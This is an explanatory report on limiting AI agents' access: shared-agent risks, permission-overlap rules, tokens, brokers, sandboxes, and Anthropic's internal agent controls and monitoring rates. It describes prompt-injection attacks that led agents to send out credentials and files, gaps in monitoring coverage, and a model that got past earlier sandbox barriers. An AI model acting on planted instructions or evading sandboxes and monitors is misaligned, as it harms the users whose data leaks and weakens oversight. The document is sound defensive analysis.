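Agents shared by a team create a further problem. Clinton lists one, Claude Tag, which teams can call on in a Slack channel, as an example of a service account. A shared agent can't simply use one employee's access, because many people give it instructions. But if it has its own identity, it may be able to reach things that the person asking can't.

Suppose an intern asks a shared agent in a chat channel why last night's payroll job failed. The agent has access to the payroll logs, which the intern isn't allowed to open. It finds the error and pastes it into the channel, along with three employees' bank details. The payroll system worked as designed, since it received a valid request from an account with permission. Security specialists call this the confused deputy problem, in which someone without access gets a program to use its own access for them. This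 can happen without malice, and the intern may not even have known that the logs were confidential.

The same thing can happen with actions. If the shared agent can restart services, anyone in the channel can restart them by asking it to. The service's log will show only the agent, so an investigator has to match the time of the restart with a message in Slack to find out who asked for it.

A delegation token for each request would fix part of this. If the token named the intern in "sub" and the agent in "act", the payroll system could check her permissions and refuse the request. But the agent could also no longer answer questions whose answers she could safely have, such as whether the payroll job had finished, unless someone gave her permission to see that information.

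Checking the permissions of the person who asks doesn't protect information from other people who read the reply. South describes a chief financial officer whose agent answers questions in a chat channel. The agent can retrieve salary data because the officer is allowed to see it, but most of the channel's members are not. To be safe, the agent should use only information that every member is allowed to see. South reports that no widely used protocol supports this. Detailed access rules can work, but they are complicated to set up.

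Limiting an agent to the documents that every member of a channel can open can also cause problems. In a channel with 30 members, adding one contractor could reduce that set to almost nothing. Someone who joins later may be able to scroll back and read answers based on documents they cannot open, even though the agent checked the membership correctly when it wrote them.

Companies can avoid some of this difficulty by controlling who is in the channel. When Anthropic assessed the risks of its incident-response agent, the worst outcome its staff could think of was that the agent would post mildly sensitive log lines in an incident channel, which already had restricted access. Restricting the channel works for an agent with one job and a known group of users, which is the kind of service account Clinton recommends. It works less well for a general assistant that anyone can call into any channel,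 because its account needs enough access to help every user. Such an agent may have less access than a senior engineer but far more than an intern, so companies need to check its permissions against those of the least privileged person who can give it instructions.

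## How is an agent's access limited to its task?

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent to fix a bug that makes her company's billing program crash on invoices dated 29 February. The agent finds the faulty line, corrects it and asks a second agent to test the fix. The engineer has 200 permissions on the company's systems, far more than the job needs.

### The overlap rule

An agent working for an employee should be able to do something only if three lists all allow it. They are the employee's own permissions, the agent's ceiling (the most that the company lets this kind of agent do, whoever runs it) and the task's grant (what this particular job needs). The agent's effective access is their overlap:

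effective access = employee's permissions ∩ agent's ceiling ∩ task's grant

The symbol ∩ keeps only what appears on both sides. The rule applies again when an agent passes work on, so the receiving agent gets at most the overlap between what the sender had and what the receiver's own ceiling allows. In the example, access shrinks from 200 permissions to two:

| Who is acting | Permissions | What they cover |
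|---|---|---|
| The engineer | 200 | Everything her job involves, including releasing code and reading customer records |
| Any coding agent she runs | 30 | Reading and editing her team's code, running tests and reading logs |
| The coding agent on this task | 4 | Reading the billing code, editing one separate copy of it (a "branch"), running the billing tests and proposing the change for review |
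| The test agent | 2 | Reading the billing code and running the billing tests |

Each list can block access that another grants by mistake. If someone writes "release code" into the task's grant, the ceiling still blocks it. If the ceiling includes a payroll repository that the engineer can't open, her own permissions keep the agent out. An agent that works under a service account lacks this last check because no employee's permissions apply, so a shared agent could show an intern payroll logs that the intern isn't allowed to open.

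That every permission in a lower row of the table also appears in the rows above it matters more than the counts. The counts are only a convenience, since an agent could do more damage with permission to release code than with fifty permissions to read logs.

In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes a similar combination of an upper limit on each role's permissions, a classifier that judges which permissions the task needs, and a list of permissions that an agent may not hold together. Noyan wants companies to use such limits to prevent misuse before they rely on detecting it, because an agent can't misuse a credential it doesn't have, however well it reasons or hides its actions.

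The timing of the grant matters too, because the coding agent will read a bug report that a customer or an attacker may have partly written. If the agent's permissions depend on what it reads, a planted sentence could widen them. *Authority Is Not a String*, a 2026 paper on coding agents, describes software that sets the maximum access for the whole task before the model has seen any text from the repository or any tool output. An agent that hands work to a helper proposes how much access the helper should get, but that access has to fall within the maximum.

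### What a token can limit

Some system has to enforce the overlap, usually through the token that the agent presents to each service. A token can limit access by scope, audience and expiry.

A token's scope defines which actions it allows, usually with a short label such as "repo:write". Its audience is the system it is meant for. The payroll system should reject a token that the coding agent was given for the code service, even if both systems use the same label for writing.

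A label like "repo:write" is too blunt for the billing bug. The agent should be able to edit one branch of one repository, but the label may cover every branch the engineer can edit. RFC 9396, a standard called Rich Authorization Requests, lets a program ask for structured details instead. A token for the code service might then contain:

```
{
  "aud": "https://code.example.com",
  "exp": 1791370800,
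  "authorization_details": [
    {
      "type": "code_change",
      "actions": ["read", "write"],
      "identifier": "billing/fix-leap-day"
    }
  ]
}
```

"Exp" is the expiry time, counted in seconds since the start of 1970. "Type" determines how the service interprets the rest of the entry, and "identifier" limits the agent to one branch. The agent needs a separate token for the test service, because this one names only the code service.

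The extra detail helps only if the service still has it when deciding whether to allow an action. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes a user who lets an agent send one summary to one person, Alice. The company's policy records both limits correctly, but the system that issues the credential reduces them to a general permission to send mail, so the mail service accepts a message to anyone. Every component has worked correctly, yet the agent can do something the user never allowed. The paper's test is whether the controls, in practice, permit only what the approved policy permits. A company can check this for the billing agent by trying to edit a different branch with its token.

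Even when an agent's access expires quickly, its permissions can change after an action is approved but before it is carried out. Shajari's *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a trading agent whose approved order waits in a queue. Before the order goes out, the market changes and the company lowers the agent's trading limit. A system that checked only at approval would still submit the old order. Even a 60-second token wouldn't prevent this if the queue's own software submits the order. Shajari's solution is to number each version of the agent's authority. If the order was approved under version 41 and the current version is 42, the last checkpoint rejects it and the agent has to ask again.

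Ibrahim and Li (2026) note in *Overlaying Governance* that a token also cannot adapt during a task, because its contents are fixed once the server issues it. They add that a coding agent that passes work to a ticketing agent would need several nested tokens. They prefer to keep the relationships among users, agents and resources in a live graph, which services check at each request. This makes access easier to change or withdraw, but every service then depends on the graph being available and correct.

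### Narrowing at each handover

When the coding agent hands the tests to the test agent, the "act" claims in a token can record that the test agent is acting for the coding agent, which is acting for the engineer. These claims don't reduce what the test agent may do. The authorization server could copy all four of the coding agent's permissions into the new token, or even the engineer's broader permissions, and the list of names would be the same. Muruaga's *Bounded Agents* starts from the observation that the token exchange standard can record who passed authority to whom but doesn't make the infrastructure calculate a smaller scope at each step.

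Muruaga's alternative is a signed record of the session's authority. A gateway outside the model keeps the record and checks it before every tool call, so the model can't talk its way past it. A scope S in this record has four parts: the resources an agent may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (X). At a handover, the gateway combines the sender's scope with the scope of the receiver's role:

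S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The first three parts can only shrink. The last uses ∪ to combine two lists of prohibitions, so none are ever removed. Suppose test agents have a ceiling of 12 permissions, including one to restart the test machines. The billing test agent still can't restart them, because the coding agent never had that permission to pass on.

The X part covers combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential document and then emailing it out. The gateway enforces it by keeping a record of what has happened in the session. Once any agent in the chain has read confidential data, the gateway blocks external messages that it would have allowed before.

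The record also includes budgets. An administrator gives each resource a blast-radius score between 0 and 1, and the chain has a maximum total. If that maximum is 1.0 and the coding agent has used 0.4, the test agent can use only resources that score 0.6 or less. Muruaga proves that the reachable blast radius never grows from one agent to the next, because an overlap of permissions can't include anything missing from one of the sets, and the score already used counts toward the next agent's total. But a company could still pass all four permissions down a chain of ten agents without breaking the rule, so someone has to decide that the test agent needs only two.

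Budgets are harder to enforce when an agent has several helpers at once. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent with permission to buy one item, which asks two other agents to buy it. If each has a limit of one, both can place an order within their limits, and the company ends up with two items. The solution is to keep a shared count and reserve the item before either agent orders it. The billing agent would need the same arrangement if it divided ten hours of computing time among five test agents.

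Strictly narrowing permissions can also prevent useful work. Clinton's incident-response agent, which had no permission to edit code, asked a second agent to write a code fix. Under the overlap rule, the second agent couldn't have edited code on its behalf, and the fix would have waited for an engineer. Anthropic relied on human review of the change, judging that at worst the agent would upload a code change containing a line from a production log. That was reasonable for one well-understood pair of agents, but it is less reasonable as a general policy, because any agent that can send a message could then use the permissions of every agent that responds.

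### What narrowing costs

Muruaga tested the design mainly on two public collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. In AgentDojo, an agent does office, banking, travel or Slack tasks while attackers plant instructions in the material it reads. Muruaga inserted the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the test didn't depend on whether the model followed the planted instructions. For InjecAgent's 1,054 prepared cases, Muruaga checked only whether the rules would block the harmful call.

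| Outcome | Without the limits | With the limits |
|---|---|---|
| Data theft succeeds (AgentDojo) | 75–100%, depending on the attack | 0% |
| Destruction succeeds (AgentDojo) | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation succeeds (AgentDojo) | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Data theft succeeds (InjecAgent) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm succeeds (InjecAgent) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Agent completes the user's task, strict limits (AgentDojo) | About 84% | About 70% |
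| Agent completes the user's task, with simulated approvals (AgentDojo) | About 84% | About 76% |

The last two rows are averages across 949 combinations of task and attack. Strict limits lowered task completion by 13.9 percentage points, so about one in six tasks that would have succeeded failed. When a simulated person could approve high-impact actions, the drop was 8.6 points, or about one in ten. Banking tasks had the largest drop, from 68.8% to 50.0% under strict limits.

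Access limits don't stop direct-harm attacks, which need only a single action that the agent already has permission to take, such as sending a payment to the wrong account. Muruaga's gateway checks the type of action and the resource, but not whether the amount or the recipient is sensible.

The 0% data theft results also depend on a complete list of forbidden combinations. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list, data theft in InjecAgent rose from 0% to 39.9%. A real company would have to write that list itself, without a benchmark to check for missing pairs. An attacker could also read data in one session and send it out in another, because the gateway's memory covers only one session. Muruaga worked alone, designed some of the attacks and has no data from a company using the system. The results are better evidence that the mechanism enforces its rules than that it would protect a real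 company as well as it did in the tests.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a 2026 review, says that researchers haven't agreed on how to judge such systems. It recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delays and the burden on users, as well as blocked attacks. By that standard, Muruaga's figures for failed tasks are as useful as the figures for blocked attacks.

### Who writes the grant?

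An engineer could list the four permissions the billing task needs, but she'd have to do the same for every other task. Researchers have tried to automate this work, mainly by calculating the permissions from the agent's plan or by having a language model write the access rules.

*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) takes the first approach. It arranges the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish into a hierarchy, treating a scope that allows more tools as broader and more sensitive. When the agent submits a plan, MiniScope uses integer programming, a method for finding the best combination of yes-or-no choices, to select the smallest set of permissions that covers every step. If the plan only reads email, the set won't include a scope that also allows deleting it. MiniScope asks the user to approve any permission she hasn't already granted, then checks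 each tool call against the approved set.

Zhu and colleagues tested the system on invented requests for ten real applications. When they asked language models to choose the permissions instead, the best commercial models found the smallest set only 70–83% of the time, and open-source models 20–34%. The system's calculation added less than a tenth to the agent's running time. The system also found six existing connections between AI products and other services that had more access than they needed. In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, it needed user confirmation for between 18% and 60% of requests, depending on the type of user.

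MiniScope can't be more precise than the scopes a service offers. If Gmail has one scope for reading all messages, the agent can read all of them, even when its task concerns only one. Zhu and colleagues also leave chains of agents to later work, so MiniScope could calculate the coding agent's permissions but not which of those the test agent should get.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write the rules. A rule can cover the details of a tool call as well as the tool, for example by allowing Slack messages only to Alice. As the agent learns more, the model proposes updates. A solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, then compares the old and new rules. The new rules take effect automatically unless they allow something the old ones didn't, in which case somebody has to approve them.

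In the billing example, the first rules might let the agent read the whole billing repository. Once the agent finds the faulty file, the model could narrow the agent's editing rights to that file without asking for approval. If an instruction planted in the bug report leads the model to propose a rule that allows emailing the source code to an outside address, the solver will flag the new permission and wait for approval.

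Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. Shi and colleagues report that agents completed about as many tasks as before. Only 6% of rule updates were requests for more access, so a person would have had few decisions to make. When people reviewed the first set of rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded.

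The 1.0% comes from a test in which Progent approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The solver's check therefore blocked nothing, and the result depends largely on the rule-writing model not being fooled. The agent also ran on GPT-4o, an old model that is easy to trick. With Claude Sonnet 4, attacks succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The proportional reduction is still large, but a company using a strong model has fewer successful attacks to prevent.

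Muruaga compared the two designs, using an earlier version of Progent with rules written by hand. Both designs blocked every attack, and the agents completed similar shares of their tasks under each. The choice of design may therefore matter less than whether the company has written good rules.

A task may not have a single smallest grant for a method to find. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines cases in which two permissions are each just enough for a task and neither is narrower than the other. For instance, if an agent has to find out how the billing program rounds dates, access to either every setting of one service or one setting of every service might be enough. The company then has to decide which it would rather expose. *Incomparable Minima* notes that MiniScope settles such cases by the weights it assigns to permissions, without discussing whether the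 best answer is unique.

A plan can also require more access than the task does. The agent might reproduce the crash with a copy of real customer invoices or with one invented invoice dated 29 February. If it plans to use the real invoices, MiniScope will correctly determine that the plan requires access to customer data. Zhou and Zhang argue that least privilege should therefore begin with the choice of plan, and that an agent should look for a plan that fits its current grant before asking for more access.

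### Taking tools away

A company can also limit an agent by removing tools, which is cruder than writing rules for each call but easier to get right. Clinton advises companies that fear losing a production database to remove the delete action from the agent's tools, since the agent won't attempt an action that isn't on its list. Administrators of Anthropic's business products can do this for each connected service, for example by letting an agent draft emails but not send them, or search files but not delete them.

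An agent's access can also be limited to reading. Claude Cowork can open a folder in one of three modes: read-only, read and write, or read and write without deleting. The third suits a task like the billing fix, although the agent can still destroy a file's contents by overwriting them. Keeping earlier versions of each file, as code repositories do, makes it possible to recover what was overwritten.

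These limits are weak if the agent also has a general-purpose tool. A coding agent usually has a shell, which can run almost any program on the computer. Removing the agent's "delete database" tool achieves little if it can do the same thing with a shell command. Clinton acknowledges that Claude Code and Claude's browser extension carry this risk, because an agent could delete a production resource through an engineer's command-line program or logged-in browser. For such agents, the database itself has to block the deletion, or the sandbox has to keep the agent from reaching the database.

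Giving an agent a tool is also different from authorizing each use of it. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, a 2026 audit of common frameworks for building agents, found that these frameworks limit which tools an agent can see but by default don't check whether a particular call is allowed. The billing agent may legitimately have a tool for running tests, but without a check on each call, it might use that tool to run another team's tests, or to run tests on expensive machines that the task doesn't need.

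### Keeping keys out of reach

The test agent has to prove its identity to the test service, which normally means having a key. A key in the agent's environment is easy to steal: the agent can print it in a log, copy it into a file or send it to an attacker. A credential broker avoids this by keeping the key somewhere else:

1. The agent sends its request to a proxy, a program that passes requests between the agent and the service. The request doesn't contain the real key.
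2. The proxy identifies the agent's session and checks whether it may make this request.
3. The proxy adds the real key and forwards the request to the service.
4. The service replies to the proxy, which returns the answer to the agent.

Clinton's principle is that an agent's environment "should never hold a credential worth stealing". When Cowork runs on Anthropic's servers, a proxy adds the keys for connected services such as email, and the keys never enter the sandbox. MiniScope similarly holds the user's credentials itself and forwards only the calls the user has allowed.

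A broker prevents the theft of keys better than their misuse. An attacker with a stolen key can use it from any computer until somebody cancels it. If the key stays with the broker, the attacker has to work through the hijacked agent, can make only the requests that the proxy allows, and loses access when the session ends. But an agent tricked into deleting test results can still ask the proxy to delete them. If the proxy adds the key to every request without checking what the request does, the agent has all the access that the key gives. The broker also holds the keys of many agents, so the company has to protect it more carefully than any single agent.

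Agents can gain new access while they work. For example, the test agent may be allowed to start a temporary machine in the cloud, and that machine may come with an account that has administrator rights. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that this can happen even when every earlier check succeeds: the agent was allowed to start a machine, the price was within budget and the provider delivered what it promised. Amazon's cloud service partly addresses this by requiring one permission to launch a machine and another to attach a particular role to it.

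Zhu and Wang propose holding each new resource in quarantine until the broker has established what the resource can do. The agent then receives a handle, a reference that works only through the broker, and never the underlying credential. Their system accepted all 20 harmless test sequences and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. They wrote both sets themselves, so this shows that the design is consistent but is little evidence of how it would handle situations they didn't foresee.

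### Sandboxes and the approved domain

Brokers protect keys, but the billing agent can also read the company's source code. A sandbox limits which files the agent can read or change, and egress control limits where it can send them. Claude Code's sandbox lets the agent read files, restricts changes to the project's folder and blocks network access unless the user allows it. Cowork's first version went further and ran the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, which could access only the folders the user had chosen.

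Anthropic considers limits like these the only defense that would have worked when one of its researchers got an employee to paste a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The instruction came from the user, so nothing about it looked abnormal to the model. Egress control could have blocked the upload, and file limits could have kept the agent out of the folder that held the employee's cloud credentials.

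Small mistakes in software can weaken a sandbox. A folder may contain a symbolic link, a file that points to another location. If the software checks the link's own location before finding out where it leads, an agent can follow it out of the permitted folder. Mistakes in timing are also a risk. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in Claude Code that let a project's files run an attacker's code before the user had said whether she trusted the project. The engineer in the example could have encountered such a flaw just by opening a repository to review someone's change.

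Egress control usually works through an allowlist, which names the only internet domains the agent may contact. Clinton calls it the strongest control against prompt injection, reasoning that a hijacked agent has nowhere to send stolen data if the company has chosen every destination. A flaw that outsiders reported in Cowork shows a gap in this reasoning.

Cowork's allowlist included api.anthropic.com because the product has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. The attack began with a malicious file in the user's folder that contained hidden instructions and an API key for the attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and used the attacker's key to upload them to Anthropic's file-storage service. The egress proxy allowed the upload because its destination was on the list, so the files reached the attacker's account.

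Keeping the user's credentials out of the virtual machine didn't help, because the attacker had supplied a credential. The virtual machine didn't fail, but Anthropic had wrongly assumed that an approved domain is a single, safe destination. It had approved api.anthropic.com so that Claude could receive answers from the model, but this also allowed uploads to any customer's account. Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a "capability grant", meaning that it gives the agent every function available at that domain.

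To fix the flaw, Anthropic put another proxy inside the virtual machine to inspect traffic to its API. The proxy passes a request only if it carries the token that Anthropic issued for that session, so it rejects an attacker's key. It also blocks headers (instructions attached to a request) that could make Anthropic's servers fetch material from elsewhere. The check has to run in the virtual machine because a request's origin can be identified only there. On Anthropic's servers, a request from Cowork looks the same as one from any other customer's program.

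The billing agent could have the same problem. If it is allowed to contact a public code-sharing site to download a library, it might also be able to upload the billing code to a stranger's account there. The company could limit the agent to downloads, let it use only the company's own account on the site, or copy the libraries it needs to an internal server and block the public site. The last option is the safest, but someone has to keep the copies up to date.

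Isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Companies often install security software on employees' computers to detect suspicious activity, but that software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine. Anthropic lets administrators collect activity records afterward, but acknowledges that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Fixed limits and approval prompts

A company can have an agent ask for permission before it acts, instead of limiting what it can do. Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked the user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. Other products ask less often. OpenAI's Codex, for example, asks only before riskier steps such as network access, according to Zhu and colleagues.

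Anthropic's records show that users approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic concluded that users paid less attention as the prompts piled up, and someone who has approved nearly every request has little reason to study the next one. The approval rate alone doesn't prove carelessness, though, because careful users would also approve 93% of requests if 93% were harmless. Experienced users turned on automatic approval about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted the agent more often while it was working, so some of them had switched from checking each step to watching for signs of trouble.

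Adding the sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, because the agent no longer needs permission for actions that can't affect anything outside the project. Users may give the remaining prompts more thought, although Anthropic hasn't published evidence that they do.

Anthropic has also automated some approvals. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model decides whether a command is safe to run. It misses about 17% of "overeager" actions, in which the agent goes beyond what the user wanted, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If an agent ran 10,000 commands and ten were overeager, the second model would stop about eight of the ten and miss two. It would also block about 40 harmless commands, so five out of six blocks would be mistakes. Anthropic calls auto mode one layer of defense inside a sandbox, not a replacement for the sandbox.

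A fixed limit doesn't depend on anyone's attention or judgment, but only if nothing can override it. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox decides which commands must run inside it. A persuasive planted instruction or a tired user's click can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox. Cowork's original design had no component that could make such an exception. Anthropic chose the stricter design partly because office workers, unlike the programmers who make up most of Claude Code's users, can't be expected to judge a shell command.

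In Muruaga's results, simulated approvals recovered about five of the fourteen percentage points lost to strict limits that nobody could override. A company can get some of that benefit by fixing the maximum set of permissions an agent may have and letting people approve changes only within it. If the coding agent traces the billing crash to a shared date library, it can ask to read that library's code. The engineer can approve the request, raising the task's grant from four permissions to five, because reading that code is among the 30 permissions that coding agents may have. She can't approve a request to release the fix to customers, however convincing it is, because releasing code isn't among the 30.

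## What access does Anthropic give its own agents?

Anthropic hasn't published a list of what its internal agents can access. The public record is mainly six documents the company released between February and August 2026. Three are risk assessments, which discuss access because restricting it limits the harm an agent can do. The others are an engineering post, a guide for security chiefs and an account of how the company responded to a series of incidents. The six documents describe some permissions plainly but leave many gaps that outsiders can fill only by inference.

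### No more than a single insider

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) says the company used Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, in research, model training, security and deployment safeguards, both with and without a person directing it. Anthropic didn't expect to give the model higher security permissions than "a single insider" has without further safeguards.

This is the closest these documents come to a general rule, and it limits an agent's access to an employee's level, not to something lower. It is a forecast, not a commitment. Anthropic also doesn't specify which insider it means, so the limit could be the access of anyone from a new recruit to a cluster administrator.

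The ceiling makes more sense for one agent than for thousands. If 1,000 employees each run an agent under their own login, each agent has at most one employee's permissions, but together the agents can reach everything the 1,000 employees can. Anthropic argues that the copies of the model would struggle to coordinate their use of this access. They would have to communicate through code changes or internal messages, which staff and monitors read, so somebody would probably notice a plan that spread to hundreds of copies over a few days. The argument doesn't cover hundreds of copies that make the same mistake independently, because they wouldn't need to communicate.

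Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), dated 7 April, covers Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that the company offered only to selected customers. The clearest statement about a missing permission is that Mythos Preview can't manage access controls, so it can't officially grant itself or another agent new access. Some employees must be able to do this, so the model has less access than they do in this respect. Anthropic doesn't explain what enforces the limit, or whether it still applies when an administrator runs the model under her own login.

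Anthropic also relies little on this limit in its own argument. Mythos Preview had the opportunity to take most of the harmful actions the company was assessing, and Anthropic concluded that limited access alone couldn't rule out any of them. The company occasionally gave the model "relatively sensitive internal access", but it didn't say what that access was, and it redacted part of the passage.

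By May, Anthropic routinely gave Claude enough access to take down an internal service, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. The company doesn't say how many agents have such access or which services they could take down. Many engineers can presumably take down a service too, so agents' access may now be closer to that of staff but no greater.

In the same post, Anthropic gives Mythos Preview as an example of a model whose blast radius was too high for release in April. Anthropic's own staff were already using the model heavily that month. This is consistent, because outside customers might include attackers, while the company knows its employees and can watch what they do. But an agent's mistakes don't depend on who is using it, and Anthropic's systems hold things few customers have, such as model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and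 run).

### The coding agent in temporary machines

Anthropic's internal coding agent is the best-documented case of an agent with less access than the staff who use it. Clinton describes it as an internal version of a system like Claude Tag, the agent that teams call on in Slack. By July 2026, it was writing more than half of the code in Anthropic's pull requests, which are proposals to merge a change into a shared codebase. It works in temporary virtual machines that the company keeps separate from its production keys and accounts, and a person reviews each change before it is merged. Clinton says these are the main reasons Anthropic can run the agent safely.

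An engineer's laptop accumulates saved keys, open sessions and old files. A temporary machine starts without them, so an attacker who hijacks the agent through a poisoned document finds no production key to steal. When the task is done, the company can delete the machine, along with anything the attacker planted there.

The attacker could still reach some source code, because the agent has to read the code it changes. Clinton doesn't disclose which repositories each machine can open, how long it lasts or which internal services it can contact. He also doesn't say whether the internal coding agent can send data only to approved destinations, as Claude Cowork can when it runs on Anthropic's servers.

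An agent separated from production can still affect it through the code it writes, because merged code runs with whatever access the production system has. If the agent writes a security flaw and the reviewer misses it, the flaw ends up in systems that the agent cannot open itself.

According to Anthropic's February account, human review covered the large majority of the important code used directly in model development and infrastructure, but only some research code. A Claude model also checked changes for common errors, security flaws and mismatches between their stated purpose and their effect, but couldn't block them. Automated tests checked some security rules directly. For example, if two machines aren't supposed to exchange traffic, a test checks that they can't.

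The human review applies to employees' code as well as the agent's, but the agent gives reviewers far more to read. Anthropic hasn't published how long its reviewers spend on a change or how many flaws they catch. Its customers came to approve most of Claude Code's permission prompts with little attention.

The figure for submitted code also leaves out much of what agents do, such as running experiments, starting computing jobs and reading internal documents. Clinton mentions agents at Anthropic that have their own accounts and work on tasks lasting several days. He also mentions agents that non-engineers on the compliance staff built on an internal platform to answer security questionnaires and check suppliers' notices. He says Anthropic usually gives an agent to a small group, watches its activity and then widens access, but he lists the permissions only for the incident-response agent.

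### Agents on an employee's machine

Employees also run agents on their own computers, where there may be no such separation. The security exercise of February 2026 showed the danger of this when Claude Code sent out an employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 runs. The malicious prompt came in an email with a request to run it. It contained instructions to read the file where Amazon's cloud tools store their keys, encode the contents and send them out.

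Anthropic's description doesn't suggest that anyone had granted the agent access to the cloud account. The key file was there for the employee's own tools, and a program running under her user account can normally read whatever she can. A written list of the agent's permissions might have mentioned only the project's code, yet the agent could reach the cloud through a file on the same disk. On a shared machine, an agent's real access includes every saved key and logged-in session it can reach. Unless someone sets limits on the files it can read and on its outbound network connections, it has nearly the same access as the employee.

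Anthropic doesn't disclose what the credentials could open or whether Claude Code's sandbox was on. The upload succeeded, so nothing was blocking that address.

Other controls might have limited what a thief could do next. Anthropic's February report lists ten that protect model weights. Employees log in with hardware keys, which a fake login page can't capture. Only company-managed devices can connect to systems containing weights. Privileged cloud identities must reauthenticate every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from outside approved network locations, so a stolen token should be useless on an attacker's own computer.

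Most of these checks are designed to stop an attacker who is somewhere else. An agent on the employee's laptop is on an approved device, usually in an approved location, and can work in a session that she opened with her hardware key. If the planted prompt had instructed Claude to use the credentials from the laptop instead of sending them elsewhere, Claude might have passed all of those checks. Anthropic hasn't published a test of this, so it is an inference from how the controls work.

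Two items on the list would work the same way against a hijacked agent as against an employee or a thief. A second employee has to approve any request for access to the weights, and limits on outgoing bandwidth slow the removal of files that run to several terabytes.

Anthropic doesn't claim that its weight security would stop a "sophisticated insider", which it defines as someone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. An agent using such an employee's login would have the same access. For agents, the company also relies on other grounds, including its finding that Opus 4.6 showed no consistent harmful goals and wasn't skilled enough to carry out a complicated plan unnoticed.

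A second Risk Report followed on 14 August and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about the 186-page document on the security blog ai.rud.is, notes that sophisticated insiders were still out of scope. The post also says that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six.

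### Which agents run in a sandbox?

In February, only some of Anthropic's autonomous coding agents ran in sandboxes. The most widely used ones had some combination of a sandbox, a list of permitted websites, access to certain internal tools, and monitors. Employees occasionally ran small prototypes from their own development environments with no further supervision, though they usually restricted the prototypes' tools.

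For agents outside a sandbox, the main check was often the employee's approval, which Claude Code requested before running any command not on the employee's allowed list. Anthropic considered this check weak, even against simple attempts to make a harmful command look relevant, because users had stopped expecting trouble. Most users also let Claude Code edit files and run simple commands, such as tests, without asking.

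By April, Anthropic was running "the most autonomous kinds" of internal use with either a sandbox or a classifier that can block commands. It hadn't tested either against the catastrophic scenarios in its risk assessment. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably get past at least one of these barriers, since the model had already got past earlier versions of them to do harmless things. It still expected the barriers to help a little, partly because an agent that tries to break through one is easier to notice.

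Agents in training and testing worked in sandboxes that weren't supposed to give them general access to Anthropic's clusters. Anthropic acknowledged that it sometimes misconfigured these sandboxes in ways that a model as capable as Mythos Preview could exploit. The company had begun using Mythos Preview to look for these weak points.

### The security drive

In early April, Anthropic's security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defenses. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 31 August 2026) gives several reasons: Mythos was valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers, the company was adding infrastructure quickly, and its use of autonomous agents had outgrown traditional ways of controlling and monitoring access.

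The effort took priority over other work, including research where necessary. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy, some researchers left model training to work on safeguards and security, and product teams stopped building most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

Anthropic reports that fewer accounts, human or software, now have standing access to systems that hold its model weights or customer data. This is the most direct evidence that the company has applied least privilege to its most sensitive systems.

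However, Anthropic gives no numbers, so the cut could have been, for example, from 500 accounts to 450 or from 500 to five. The company also doesn't say how many of the accounts belonged to employees and how many to software, or whether any of the software accounts belonged to agents rather than ordinary programs. People and software both lost access, but that doesn't show which now has less.

Two other changes affect agents whatever account they use. Anthropic's computing clusters now block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests that at least some of them allowed it before. How well this protects the company depends on the exceptions, which it hasn't published. Anthropic's internal services also have to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a hijacked program can't get a response just by being inside the network.

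Anthropic also retired shared internal services and old configurations, isolated its workloads more tightly, and extended its machine monitoring so that staff can see unusual behavior as it happens.

### How much Anthropic monitors

Anthropic relies heavily on monitoring because many of its agents have broad access, though monitoring doesn't reduce that access. Some monitors block an action before it takes effect. Others check records of what agents have already done, so they are useful mainly when the company can undo the damage or learn from it.

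In February, more than 90% of Anthropic's employees had at least a tenth of their Claude Code agents' code edits and shell commands checked by a Claude model. It raised about 10,000 flags a week. Other models filtered and summarized these, and a researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic let a small minority of employees opt out, for example because they used Claude Code on customers' data and the monitor couldn't yet provide the privacy protection this required. At least some of the unmonitored work therefore involved sensitive data.

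The August report lists different sampling rates for different kinds of internal traffic, according to ai.rud.is. The rates match those Anthropic gave in April.

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from the most common agent software | Output only | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
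| Consequential tool calls from the most common coding-agent software | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other internal traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

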